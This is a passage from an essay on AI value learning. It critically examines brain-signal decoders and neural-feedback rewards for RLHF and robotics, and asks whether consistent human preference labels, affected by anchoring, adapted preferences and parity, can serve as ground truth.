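Sotala argues for treating feelings as the best guide to values. The argument starts from reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which an agent receives at a particular moment, and value, which is the reward it can expect from a state onwards. On this account, the brain groups situations that have led to reward into concepts, which take on affect, meaning that they feel good or bad. Human values are these concepts, and their affect encodes, at least in part, how valuable the brain expects each situation to be.

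Affect behaves somewhat like a value function. In reinforcement learning, an agent passes the value of a state back to the states that lead to it. If meeting a snake is worth −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, a zoo visit that always ends at the snake house is worth −9 and an invitation to the zoo is worth −8.1. Sotala describes fear spreading this way, from snakes to zoos and then to any occasion when someone might suggest a zoo. Affect also changes with the body's needs. Rats usually dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that condition.

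This could help a value learner estimate how someone would feel about an option they have never encountered, based on the concepts the option involves. It could also help the learner predict that a person's answers will differ when they are hungry and when they are full, so the learner wouldn't have to treat the difference as noise.

Sotala focuses on liking because of an intuition that things people want without liking are closer to compulsions, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He acknowledges that the theory doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. It also wouldn't have predicted that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas. He says the theory isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, so the evidence above shows only that it fits what researchers already knew.

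The easiest way for a system to improve a person's affect might also be to change the brain that produces it. Sotala proposes checking whether the person would approve of that change, given their present values. This is a sensible safeguard, but it puts Nadia's present feeling about being rewired ahead of how wonderful she would feel afterwards, and affect alone doesn't explain why the earlier feeling should take priority.

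A more modest view treats felt reward as evidence about a person's values that can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ruth objects to blunt replies and, independently, a 20% chance that she has a headache. Either would make her feel bad when she reads a blunt reply, and nothing else would. The chance that she feels bad is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. If she feels bad, the chance that she objects to bluntness rises to 83% (0.5/0.6). If we then learn that she had a headache, it drops back to 50%, because the headache already explains the feeling. People seem to reason like this when they blame a bad evening on tiredness rather than the company.

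The weak point is deciding what counts as interference. Perhaps the headache distorted Ruth's reaction, or perhaps she values bluntness only when she is well. Both explanations fit any feeling she could report. Someone who enjoys cruelty but refuses to act on it presents a similar problem, because the enjoyment is real but most of us would count the refusal as the value. Better sensors would record the enjoyment more accurately, but they wouldn't show whether an AI should serve the enjoyment or the refusal.

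### How a decoder gets its labels

This research most often uses three recording methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp. It is fast but poor at locating the source of the activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain. It locates activity much better, but it takes seconds and the person must lie still in a scanner. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also tracks blood oxygen, using light shone through the forehead. It is portable but reaches only the surface of the brain.

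Researchers have to train a decoder to turn these devices' signals into labels such as "satisfied" or "sad". They show people a stimulus, record the signal, cut it into short stretches and label each one. They then train a classifier to predict the labels and test it on stretches that they held back. The decoder's output therefore means whatever the labels meant, and there are two common sources of labels.

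SEED, a dataset that Zheng and Lu introduced in 2015, labels viewers' emotions according to the film clip they watched. Fifteen people watched fifteen Chinese film clips, which the researchers had chosen in advance as positive, neutral or negative. Everyone who watched a comedy gets the label "positive", even if it bored them. DEAP (Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues, 2012) uses the viewers' own ratings instead. Thirty-two people watched forty one-minute music videos and rated each from 1 to 9 for qualities such as how pleasant their feelings were and how much they liked the video. Researchers usually split these ratings at the midpoint, so a 5.1 gets the same label as a 9 and the opposite label from a 4.9.

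Zheng and Lu's best classifier was right about 86% of the time on SEED's three categories. The original DEAP paper reported about 58% accuracy in telling pleasant from unpleasant using EEG, and always guessing the more common answer would have been right at least as often. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but SEED's labels are probably easier to predict because they depend only on the film. Anything that comedies have in common, such as laughter on the soundtrack, can therefore help the classifier, even if it has little to do with what the viewer feels.

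To check a SEED decoder, a researcher should test it on viewers who reported finding the comedy dull. If it still returns "positive" for them, it has learned to recognise the film rather than the viewer's feelings. A DEAP decoder should predict how far a person's rating differs from other people's ratings of the same video, because otherwise it could succeed by recognising popular videos. Any instability in the ratings also affects the decoder, and researchers can't measure that instability with DEAP because participants didn't rate the same videos again in a second session.

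Self-reports can also serve as labels without any brain recording. Mazeika and colleagues collected reports covering 27 emotions from about 13 viewers for each of 61,046 silent video clips, and trained models to predict the distribution of answers. Predicting the distribution preserves disagreement that a majority label would hide. This approach doesn't show whether the same viewer would report the same emotion a week later, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating the labels as accurate for individuals.

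Studies can leave unstable reports out of their results. For *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from ten people as they judged 130 AI-generated images. Participants marked each image "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", then immediately judged it again. The researchers discarded every image on which the two answers differed, reasoning that ambiguity would not produce a clear brain signal. Their best decoder matched participants' answers on the remaining images 80.68% of the time, using only the signal from before they pressed the button.

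That is a respectable result for a scalp recording, and the timing makes it less likely that the decoder was detecting finger movement. But the result can't show that the signal is steadier than the report, because the researchers had removed the cases in which the report was unsteady. It also can't show that the signal is more accurate, because the scoring counted the decoder as wrong in the 19% of cases where its output differed from the person's report.

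Researchers would need a measure independent of both the brain signal and the person's report to show that the signal improves on the report. For instance, they could test whether Monday's recording predicts Thursday's choice better than Monday's answer does. Zhang and colleagues collected the decoder's training data from each person in a single session of about an hour and a half, so those data can't be used to test this.

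### Another day, another head

Decoders are less accurate on a new session, and less accurate still on a new person. *Identifying Stable Patterns over Time for Emotion Recognition from EEG*, by Zheng, Zhu and Lu, reports accuracy on the SEED dataset of about 91% within a session and about 79% when training on one session and testing on another. In related work by Zheng and Lu, an ordinary classifier trained on other people was about 57% accurate on a new person, compared with 33% for guessing. The 79% figure may overstate accuracy on new sessions, because participants saw the same fifteen clips each time.

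The drop between people is steeper in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-five people wore an fNIRS headband while they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two simple video games. The researchers used decoders to tell good performance from bad and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms and was 0.50 at chance.

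A decoder trained and tested on one person scored 0.79. Decoders trained on a group and tested on other data from that group averaged 0.66 across the six conditions. When tested on a person outside the training group, they averaged 0.49, which rose to 0.55 after calibration with a fifth of that person's data.

Even the score of 0.79 may be too high. The decoders worked on windows of about five to seven seconds, each starting one or two seconds after the last. A six-second window shares five sixths of its recording with a window that starts one second later, so unless overlapping windows are kept out of opposite sides of the train-test split, the decoder is partly tested on data it was trained on. Once the agent started failing, it also kept failing for the rest of the episode, so any slow change in the signal could correlate with the labels.

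*The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* (2021) shows how serious this problem can be. An earlier project seemed to decode which kind of object people were looking at, but it had shown all the pictures of each kind together. The methods failed when the pictures appeared in mixed order. Tests on new people mostly avoid this problem, which may partly explain why their results look so much worse.

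Some of the fall also reflects real differences between brains. In *Systems, Subjects, Sessions* (2017), Melnik and colleagues recorded four people three times with each of four EEG systems. Differences between people accounted for 32% of the variance in the signal, differences between systems for 9%, and differences between sessions for 1%. The sample was tiny, and the tasks were standard laboratory ones such as watching flickering lights, so a signal related to value could easily vary more from day to day.

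### Reliability in the scanner

The best-known figures for fMRI come from *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020), which found poor reliability by the usual standards. The average intraclass correlation was 0.397 across 90 earlier experiments with 1,008 participants. In two further datasets with 65 people in total, the values for regions of interest in 11 common tasks ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

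The intraclass correlation in this research is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between people. It can be low even when a brain region responds dependably in everyone. Suppose a region's response to a frightening face averages 10 units, people's true responses have a standard deviation of 1, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.2. The correlation is 1/(1 + 1.44), or 0.41, even though almost every recording will show a strong response. The measure would be good at telling a frightening face from a blank screen but poor at identifying the most fearful people. A value learner that compares one person's responses to two replies needs a measure that reliably distinguishes stimuli within a person, which Elliott and colleagues weren't testing.

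Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable, but It Depends on What You Measure* that Elliott and colleagues had averaged activity over single regions, and that patterns combining many parts of the brain can be much more reliable. *Effect Sizes and Test-Retest Reliability of the fMRI-Based Neurologic Pain Signature* (Han, Ashar and colleagues, 2022) reports the reliability of one such pattern, trained to track pain. Reliability was 0.84 within a day, with about 70 trials per person; 0.74 after five days, with 30 trials; and 0.46 after a month, with five trials.

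The smaller number of trials is enough to explain the low figure after a month, without assuming that the signal fades with time. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises as measurements are added, 0.46 from five trials corresponds to about 0.84 from thirty. This is encouraging for pain, which experimenters can produce on demand and repeat thirty times, but they can't give someone thirty identical experiences of failing an exam and wanting to be consoled.

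### Has the signal moved, or has the person?

Suppose a decoder gives Ruth's reaction to the blunt reply a satisfaction score of 0.8 on Monday and 0.5 on Thursday. She may like the reply less, or the electrode cap may have sat a centimeter further back, or she may have been sweating and the electrodes made poorer contact.

A developer could show Ruth the same reference replies on both days, such as one that is obviously lucid and one that is garbled. If only the score for the blunt reply has fallen, the change is more likely to be about bluntness. If all the scores have fallen together, either the equipment has shifted or Ruth is in a bad mood. A flash of light, which has little to do with value, can help to distinguish these two causes, because moving the cap should change her response to the flash more than a bad mood would.

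Developers usually correct for drift by recalibrating the decoder with some new ratings at the start of each session. This probably improves accuracy, but it also fits the decoder to Ruth's reports from Thursday. If the developer bought the headset to avoid the day-to-day changes in her reports, recalibrating brings those changes back into the labels.

### Rewards from brain data

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding brain signals to the training of large models. He works at a neurotechnology company, and the paper is theoretical. He argues that everything people say and do starts as brain activity, so recordings may hold information that never reaches their behaviour, such as hesitation or effort. His version of RLHF, reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB), trains the model to maximise the average of this sum over many prompts and replies:

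$$R + \alpha V - \beta D$$

$R$ is the reply's score from an ordinary reward model, and $V$ is a number derived from activity in brain regions associated with reward and value. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $V$ counts. $D$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give the reply than it was at its starting point, so the last term, weighted by $\beta$, discourages the model from moving far from that point. Since nobody can scan an annotator for every reply the model produces during training, a second model would usually have to predict the brain signal.

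Suppose the blunt reply scores 2 from the reward model and 0.1 from the brain signal, while the consoling reply scores 1 and 0.9. Ignoring the last term, the blunt reply has the higher total if $\alpha$ is below 1.25, and the consoling reply does if $\alpha$ is above it. The annotators preferred the blunt reply, but their brains responded more to the consoling one. The developer decides between the two by choosing $\alpha$, and no recording can determine what that value should be.

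Donoso presents the brain data as a complement to ratings. He suggests that automatic brain responses offer "a degree of objectivity and immediacy" that ratings lack. The responses do seem immediate, but a person might overrule their automatic response to a reply after reflection. He also acknowledges that activity in a region doesn't straightforwardly reveal a particular mental process. He says the ventral striatum, one of the regions he would use, is involved in reward prediction, effort, novelty-seeking and the confirmation of a new rule. A stronger signal there might mean that the annotator valued the reply, or only that they hadn't expected it.

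Using brain signals to judge an annotator's confidence is a less ambitious idea in the same paper, and perhaps a better one. If a signal showed that the annotator was unsure about a rating, the developer could give that rating less weight, but the reward would still come from what the annotator said.

Donoso cites the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence. Zhang's team used its decoder to control an image generator. If the EEG suggested that the user was unsatisfied, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt for another attempt, up to five times. With one generator, the share of images that users called satisfactory rose from 33% to 65%.

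An 80% accurate decoder could produce a gain of that size just by rejecting bad images. If every new image had the same 33% chance of satisfying the user, five rounds of checking would leave them satisfied about 64% of the time. For Stable Diffusion XL, which started at 3%, the same calculation gives about 10%. The reported figure was 28%, so the rewritten prompts must also have helped. To find out how much the EEG contributed, the researchers would have to compare their system with one that always rewrites the prompt five times, or one that stops at random.

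It is also doubtful that this decoder detects a value. Many of the prompts had requirements that anyone could check, such as seven ice cubes and three coins in the image. Someone who counts six ice cubes will be unsatisfied, but the signal may show only that they noticed the mistake.

### Robots that learn from noticed errors

Most of the robot experiments aimed to detect mistakes. When people see something go wrong, EEG often shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a decoder on recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make errors. The reward is one minus the decoder's estimate of the probability of an error response, added to ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

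Late in training, a simulated arm with this extra reward moved a can past some obstacles in 39% of attempts. An arm with only the ordinary rewards never succeeded, and one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded in 54% of attempts. The decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate for most participants, even though the researchers trained each person's decoder on data from the others. Error responses therefore seem to transfer between people much better than the fNIRS signals did.

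Kim and colleagues trained a simulated arm by replaying EEG recordings of 12 people from an earlier experiment with a different robot, so none of those people saw the arm move. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' claim that the arm learned people's implicit preferences, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles. Some rule has to match each replayed error response to a bad movement by the arm, and that rule determines what counts as bad. The experiment does show that a robot can learn from an error signal as noisy as real EEG.

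*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also uses decoded error responses, here to train a seven-jointed robot arm to reach past obstacles. The arm learned faster than with sparse rewards alone, but its performance depended on the weight given to the brain signal.

An error response depends on what the observer thinks the robot is trying to do. If Omar believes the robot is meant to put the can on the left, he may show an error response when it puts the can on the right, even if he doesn't care where the can ends up or is pleased with the result. The signal could still help a robot that already has the right goal to detect its mistakes.

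In the fNIRS research, the 2025 decoders learned to predict how well the agent was performing, as judged by nearly optimal computer policies, so the label didn't depend on the observer. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues then used recordings from 21 of the participants to train a simulated robot to pick up and place a cube (*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, 2026). Learning improved when they used the decoded signal to adjust the robot's estimates of how good each action was, and improved modestly when they used it to choose which past attempts the robot learned from. Adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference.

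The researchers also flipped some of the decoder's outputs at random, and the gains shrank. They take this as a sign that the improvement came from the neural signal. The result shows that accurate outputs matter, but accuracy here meant matching the performance labels, which the researchers already had. A robot that received those labels directly would presumably have learned at least as well.

Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not reflect the participant's true judgement, and suggest capturing user preferences more directly. A first test could have two people watch the same robot, one told that the cube belongs on the left and the other that it belongs on the right. If the decoder gives the same output for both, it is tracking the robot's performance. If the outputs differ, they contain some information about the observer's goal, and the researchers could then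 repeat the test with people who chose the goals for themselves.

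## Whether consistency within one person is enough

A developer who has no independent measure of what Omar values can still ask him again. Suppose Omar compares the two exam replies in five sessions, several days apart, and picks the blunt one every time. The developer may be tempted to stop asking and treat his answer as ground truth, at least for Omar.

### The case for consistency

Someone tossing a coin would give five matching answers only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), while someone with a firm preference would do so nearly every time. The streak is about 16 times as likely if Omar has a firm preference as if he is guessing. The developer can also use the streak to predict his next answer. And if his choices among many different replies are consistent with one another, a single utility function can describe them and predict choices he hasn't made yet.

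But the factor of 16 only compares a firm preference with guessing. As with Nadia's cake, the streak doesn't show why he kept choosing the blunt reply, so the developer still has to find out. He may value candour, he may read "helpful" as "informative", or he may be picking the reply on the left, if the blunt one always appears there.

Orderly behaviour across a group is weaker evidence than one person's repeated answers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), cite Becker's point that shoppers who chose at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a product when its price rose. For example, if people each spend a random share of $60 on wine, they will spend $30 on average, which buys three bottles at $10 but only one and a half at $20.

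### What a utility function adds

People's answers can also be consistent in the sense that their answers to different questions fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 is about this kind of consistency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, it places four conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
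- **Transitivity:** someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** adding the same chance of the same third prize to two lotteries doesn't change which one the person prefers.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function $u$ for which the person always prefers the lottery $L$ with the higher expected utility, where $p_k$ is the chance of outcome $O_k$:

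$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$$

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They find Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has to be 0.75. As with reward functions, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the numbers locate Bangkok between the other two but don't show how good any of the holidays is. One person could love the idea of Cardiff and another could just dislike it less than the other two, and both could have the same numbers.

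Giving the same answer every time doesn't guarantee that a utility function exists. The economist Allais described choices like these, in which one of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

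Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1, because Lottery 2 is certain, and Lottery 3 to Lottery 4, because they may win nothing either way. The first preference requires $34u(2400)$ to be greater than $u(0) + 33u(2500)$, and the second requires it to be smaller. Someone could make these two choices in every session, with a test-retest agreement of 100%, yet no utility function of this kind would fit those choices. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a person has made a mistake.

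A utility function that fits a person's preferences may not describe anything in their mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences, in the sense of what he is disposed to do. A representation theorem would still assign Holmes his old utilities, although he now wants something else.

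The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* replies that when someone acts like an expected utility maximiser, the best explanation is usually that they have the beliefs and desires in question. This is reasonable as a default, because blows to the head that change only desires are rare. It is less convincing when we know of another cause for the orderly choices.

The numbers may also reflect a person's attitude to risk, as well as how much they would enjoy each outcome. Someone who dislikes gambling may demand a 3/4 chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, even if their enjoyment of Bangkok would be halfway between their enjoyment of the other two. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) recounts that Savage, who extended the theorem, warned against confusing utilities derived from gambles with an older notion of utility for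 outcomes that are certain.

The theorem also gives no one a reason to promote what $u$ measures. An engineer could write down a utility function for the bank machine on which paying out cash scores 1 and refusing scores 0, but nobody would be obliged to bring the machine more customers. If we ought to help Omar get what he prefers, the reason must be something else, such as his wellbeing or his right to decide.

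### Orderly prices from an arbitrary number

Ariely and colleagues found that people can give orderly answers around an arbitrary starting point. In their first experiment, they showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the highest price they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

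Students in the top fifth by digits offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09. Across the six products, the top fifth offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The digits correlated with the prices at between 0.32 and 0.52, so they accounted for only about 10% to 27% of the variance. Each fifth contained only 11 students.

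Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with an example. Suppose a shopper would consider paying $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she could say yes or no. If she says yes, she then has to value the rare bottle at more than $25 too. Her later answers are coherent because she remembers the first, which was close to arbitrary.

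The second experiment used an unpleasant sound, so that participants could sample what they were pricing. First, 132 people at MIT listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. The researchers then asked some of them whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no number. All participants then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, three times for each length.

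Those who had started with 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40. Everyone's prices rose sensibly with the length of the sound, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. The gap between the groups didn't shrink over the nine trials, even as people gained experience of the sound.

If a developer had collected only these prices from one participant, the prices would look like good labels. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the effect of the starting number, and a new starting number might not either. In a later experiment, every participant eventually saw 10, 50 and 90 cents, each with a different sound. By the third sound, people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, compared with 45 cents for those who had started at 10, even though the most recent number they had seen was lower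 than the other group's. The reliable test is to assign different starting numbers to different people before anyone answers, so the developer can't detect the problem by studying one person.

Agreement between people can also hide the influence of a starting price. When participants bid against each other in small groups, with all the bids written on a board, the bids within each group converged. But groups that had started at 10 cents asked for an average of 67 cents to hear a minute of the sound, while groups that had started at $1 asked for an average of $2.11.

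The experiments took place in single sittings, so they don't show that people would give the same price a week later. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes such influences as persisting over longer series of decisions, but a developer would want a retest after several days.

Later studies also suggest that the original effects were unusually large. Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects* that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early research. These results make it doubtful that most people's prices are largely arbitrary. But coherent answers still don't show that a person has a settled value, because we should expect them whether the starting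 number had a large effect or none.

A developer can't easily solve this by removing the people most swayed by starting numbers, because current measurements don't reliably identify them (Röseler, Weber et al.'s 2024 meta-analysis, *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*).

Rankings seemed more stable than prices, which is more reassuring. In a version with social security numbers and sounds up to ten minutes long, students with above-median numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen, and the others asked for $3.55. But the number had no detectable effect on how they ranked the sound's annoyance against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus. This may seem to favour training on comparisons instead of prices or scores.

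Comparisons can also depend on what a person considered first. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade and various lengths of the sound. Those who had first considered one minute of sound would endure up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would endure up to 162 seconds. People may know that a larger drink is worse than a smaller one without having a settled rate for trading the drink against the sound. A reward function for a chatbot needs such rates, for example between accuracy and warmth.

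### Other stable answers that mislead

Asking Omar the same question again can't reveal that he always interprets "helpful" in the same way, but a different question might, such as which reply he would want a friend to receive. If he chooses the consoling one, his earlier labels probably recorded his judgement of how informative the replies were.

Some biases are just as stable. If Omar always picks the reply on the left, his answers will match whenever the developer repeats the layout, but never when the developer swaps the sides. Swapping the sides wouldn't reveal a preference for longer replies, but padding the shorter reply with empty sentences could. If Omar then prefers the padded version, length affects his choices. This is less clearly a bias than favoring the left side, since Omar could say that he values thoroughness.

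Adapted preferences are an even harder case. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides the grapes beyond his reach are sour. Suppose Grace left school at twelve because her family couldn't pay for it. Every month, a careers chatbot offers her training courses or nearby cleaning jobs, and she picks the cleaning jobs. She understands the question, answers sincerely and takes the jobs, so her labels would pass most quality checks.

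Asking her again each month can't expose the problem, because her circumstances stay the same. The developer would have to change them, for instance by offering a funded course with childcare and letting her try it for a few weeks. If the chatbot instead learns from her answers and stops mentioning courses, it removes the experience that might have changed her mind.

Even if Grace then chooses the course, the developer hasn't shown that her earlier preference was defective. She may have developed a new taste, or the other students may have influenced her. And not every adaptation is a loss. Someone who has become deaf and doesn't want her hearing back has also adjusted to her circumstances, but many deaf people would object to a system that discounted her answer for that reason. To treat Grace's preference differently from the deaf person's, the developer needs a view about which circumstances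 were unjust or which options a person ought to have.

### Good reasons to change an answer

A person can also give different answers without making an error. In the simplest case, two options are equally good, so the person loses nothing by alternating between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that sometimes neither option is better, yet they aren't equal either.

Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Someone adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet. The sorbet and the plain pie therefore weren't equally tasty, because if they had been, the improved pie would be tastier than the sorbet. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they differ in value but the difference doesn't favour either one. She thinks many choices between careers, cities and partners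 are like this.

A single score per option can't represent this pattern. Suppose you choose at random between the sorbet and either version of the pie, but pick the pie with cream over the plain pie 95% of the time. If the developer collects the same number of choices for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the sorbet halfway between the two pies, with a gap of about 0.66 on each side. The model then predicts that you'll choose the pie with cream over the sorbet, and the sorbet over the plain pie, 66% of the time each, when you actually choose at random in both cases. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option a range of scores can't represent parity either.

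Philosophers dispute whether parity exists. It may instead be vague which dessert is tastier, and Chang grants that the whipped cream argument alone doesn't rule this out. She also argues that a pair that seems hard to compare is still comparable if small steps connect it to a pair that people can clearly compare, since no single small step could make two comparable things incomparable. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument most plausibly resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. Developers can use the example without settling the dispute, since alternating between the desserts seems reasonable on either view.

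Parity complicates the test for indifference that adds the date of the next exam to the blunt reply. If the addition doesn't tip Ruth towards that reply, she may have no opinion, or she may have thought hard and found the replies on a par. A larger change can help to tell these apart. Chang points out that a generous slice of pie can still beat a thimbleful of sorbet. Similarly, if Ruth had found the replies on a par, she should choose the blunt one once the developer cuts the consoling one down to the word "Sorry", while someone with no opinion may still answer at random.

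Most preference datasets can't record parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are just choices and a person has to choose, Completeness holds automatically. A form with two buttons and no way to skip therefore records complete preferences even for people who haven't ranked the options.

On Chang's account, someone who faces options on a par can commit to one, which gives them a new reason to choose it, or drift into one without committing. Both are rational, and a person can undo a commitment a moment later. So consistent choices won't show whether someone committed or drifted. A law student and a philosophy student may each be consistent for years because they committed to their subject, while another law student may be just as consistent because law was the safe option that pleased his parents.

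People also have good reason to respond to context. Sen's example is a guest who politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but would take it if there were a second one. Her choice between that apple and nothing reverses when another apple is added, which breaks the usual rules for consistent choice. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. Hudík argues in *When x Becomes x′* that a reversal is inconsistent only if the options stayed the same, and that choice theorists have no systematic test of when they do.

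New information can also justify a reversal. If Omar reads that blunt replies lead many students to drop out and switches to the consoling reply because he wants students to pass, both his answers express the same value. A developer who kept only matching answers would discard his better-informed label and keep the labels of annotators who hadn't read the evidence.

Discarding unstable answers can therefore bias a dataset. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators always prefer the blunt reply, while the other 60 prefer it for calm students and the consoling reply for upset ones. The prompt doesn't mention the student's mood, so in each of two sessions, each of these 60 is equally likely to imagine a calm student or an upset one. On average, 15 of them pick the blunt reply twice, 15 pick the consoling reply twice, and 30 switch.

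Before filtering, 70% of the labels are for the blunt reply. If the developer drops the 30 people who switched, 55 of the remaining 70, or 79%, favour it. Yet 60% of the original annotators want upset students to get the consoling reply. The developer could have learned this by asking the people who switched what they had pictured, and then adding the student's mood to the prompt.

### Stricter tests than repetition

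Repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a label to count as ground truth, so a developer could require other evidence. The label might have to stay the same when the question is reworded, predict the person's real choices, fit their related attitudes, or be one they endorse on reflection.

Rewording the question helps separate a view about the replies from a reaction to one phrase. But the developer has to decide which rewordings keep the question the same, which is Hudík's problem again. "Half a minute" and "30 seconds" clearly mean the same thing, "more helpful" and "kinder" don't, and "more helpful" and "more useful" are somewhere in between. Deciding that a change in wording shouldn't matter is a small normative assumption, though often uncontroversial. Rewording also wouldn't catch every arbitrary answer. A participant who remembers asking for 60 cents for 30 seconds of noise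 will probably ask for 60 cents for half a minute.

Real choices expose answers that people give only because nothing depends on them, so they are a better measure of what people will do. But in the 132-person experiment, an arbitrary starting number changed participants' real choices as well as the prices they stated. Participants actually heard the sound whenever a randomly drawn payment was higher than their price. Those who had started at 50 cents listened to an average of 2.8 sounds and earned $1.53, while those who had started at 10 cents listened to 4.5 and earned $2.16.

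Checking related attitudes would have worked better here. If people with high social security numbers really minded the noise more, they should have ranked it as more annoying, but they didn't. Such a mismatch is useful evidence that something other than dislike affected the price. But attitudes can also fit together because they share an unfortunate cause. Grace may also think that courses are for other people and that she was never clever, and both beliefs fit her choice. When attitudes do conflict, the developer still needs another basis for deciding which one to correct.

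Reflection seems the most promising standard for Grace and for the anchored shoppers. A developer could tell participants that their social security number had probably raised their price, and ask whether they wanted to keep that price. Many would presumably revise it, though they might not know what price to give instead. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a follow-up by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. These people had no existing preference to discover, so reflection would produce a new one.

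Reflection produces another label, which may depend on who asks, how long the person has to think and which facts they hear first. The developer can measure how stable it is by asking again. Giving this label priority over the person's other answers is a normative assumption, because it ranks what they think when calm above what they think when hungry, tired or in love. Many people would accept this, but some decisions look worse after long deliberation only because the person no longer has a clear sense of how they felt.

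### The reply from revealed preference

Defenders of revealed preference can object that all these tests are for something their theory doesn't require. If a preference is a pattern in choices, there is no truer preference behind it that the choices could fail to reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thoma and Vredenburgh among those who have recently defended the theory, at least for empirical economics. An economist forecasting wine sales can add the starting price to the model as one more influence on demand without deciding what the shopper really wants.

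This is a good reply for forecasting, but a system that acts to satisfy the preferences it has learned can also change them. In the auctions, people who had started at 10 cents received an average of 8 cents per sound, and people who had started at $1 received 59 cents. Both groups got at least what they had asked for. A system that counted satisfied preferences as success could do equally well with either group, and it would save money by mentioning the lower number first.

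A defender can also appeal to respect for the person, since outsiders who claim to know someone's true preferences have often been wrong or self-serving, and a person's choices are at least their own. This is a serious reason to be careful with Grace, and it may justify following her choice even if deprivation shaped it. But it rests on a normative premise about who should decide, and it would support following her choice even if she made it only once.

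The argument also applies only to decisions that are the person's own to make. Grace is choosing her own job, but Omar is labelling replies that a chatbot will send to other people.

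## What can serve as the target when answers vary

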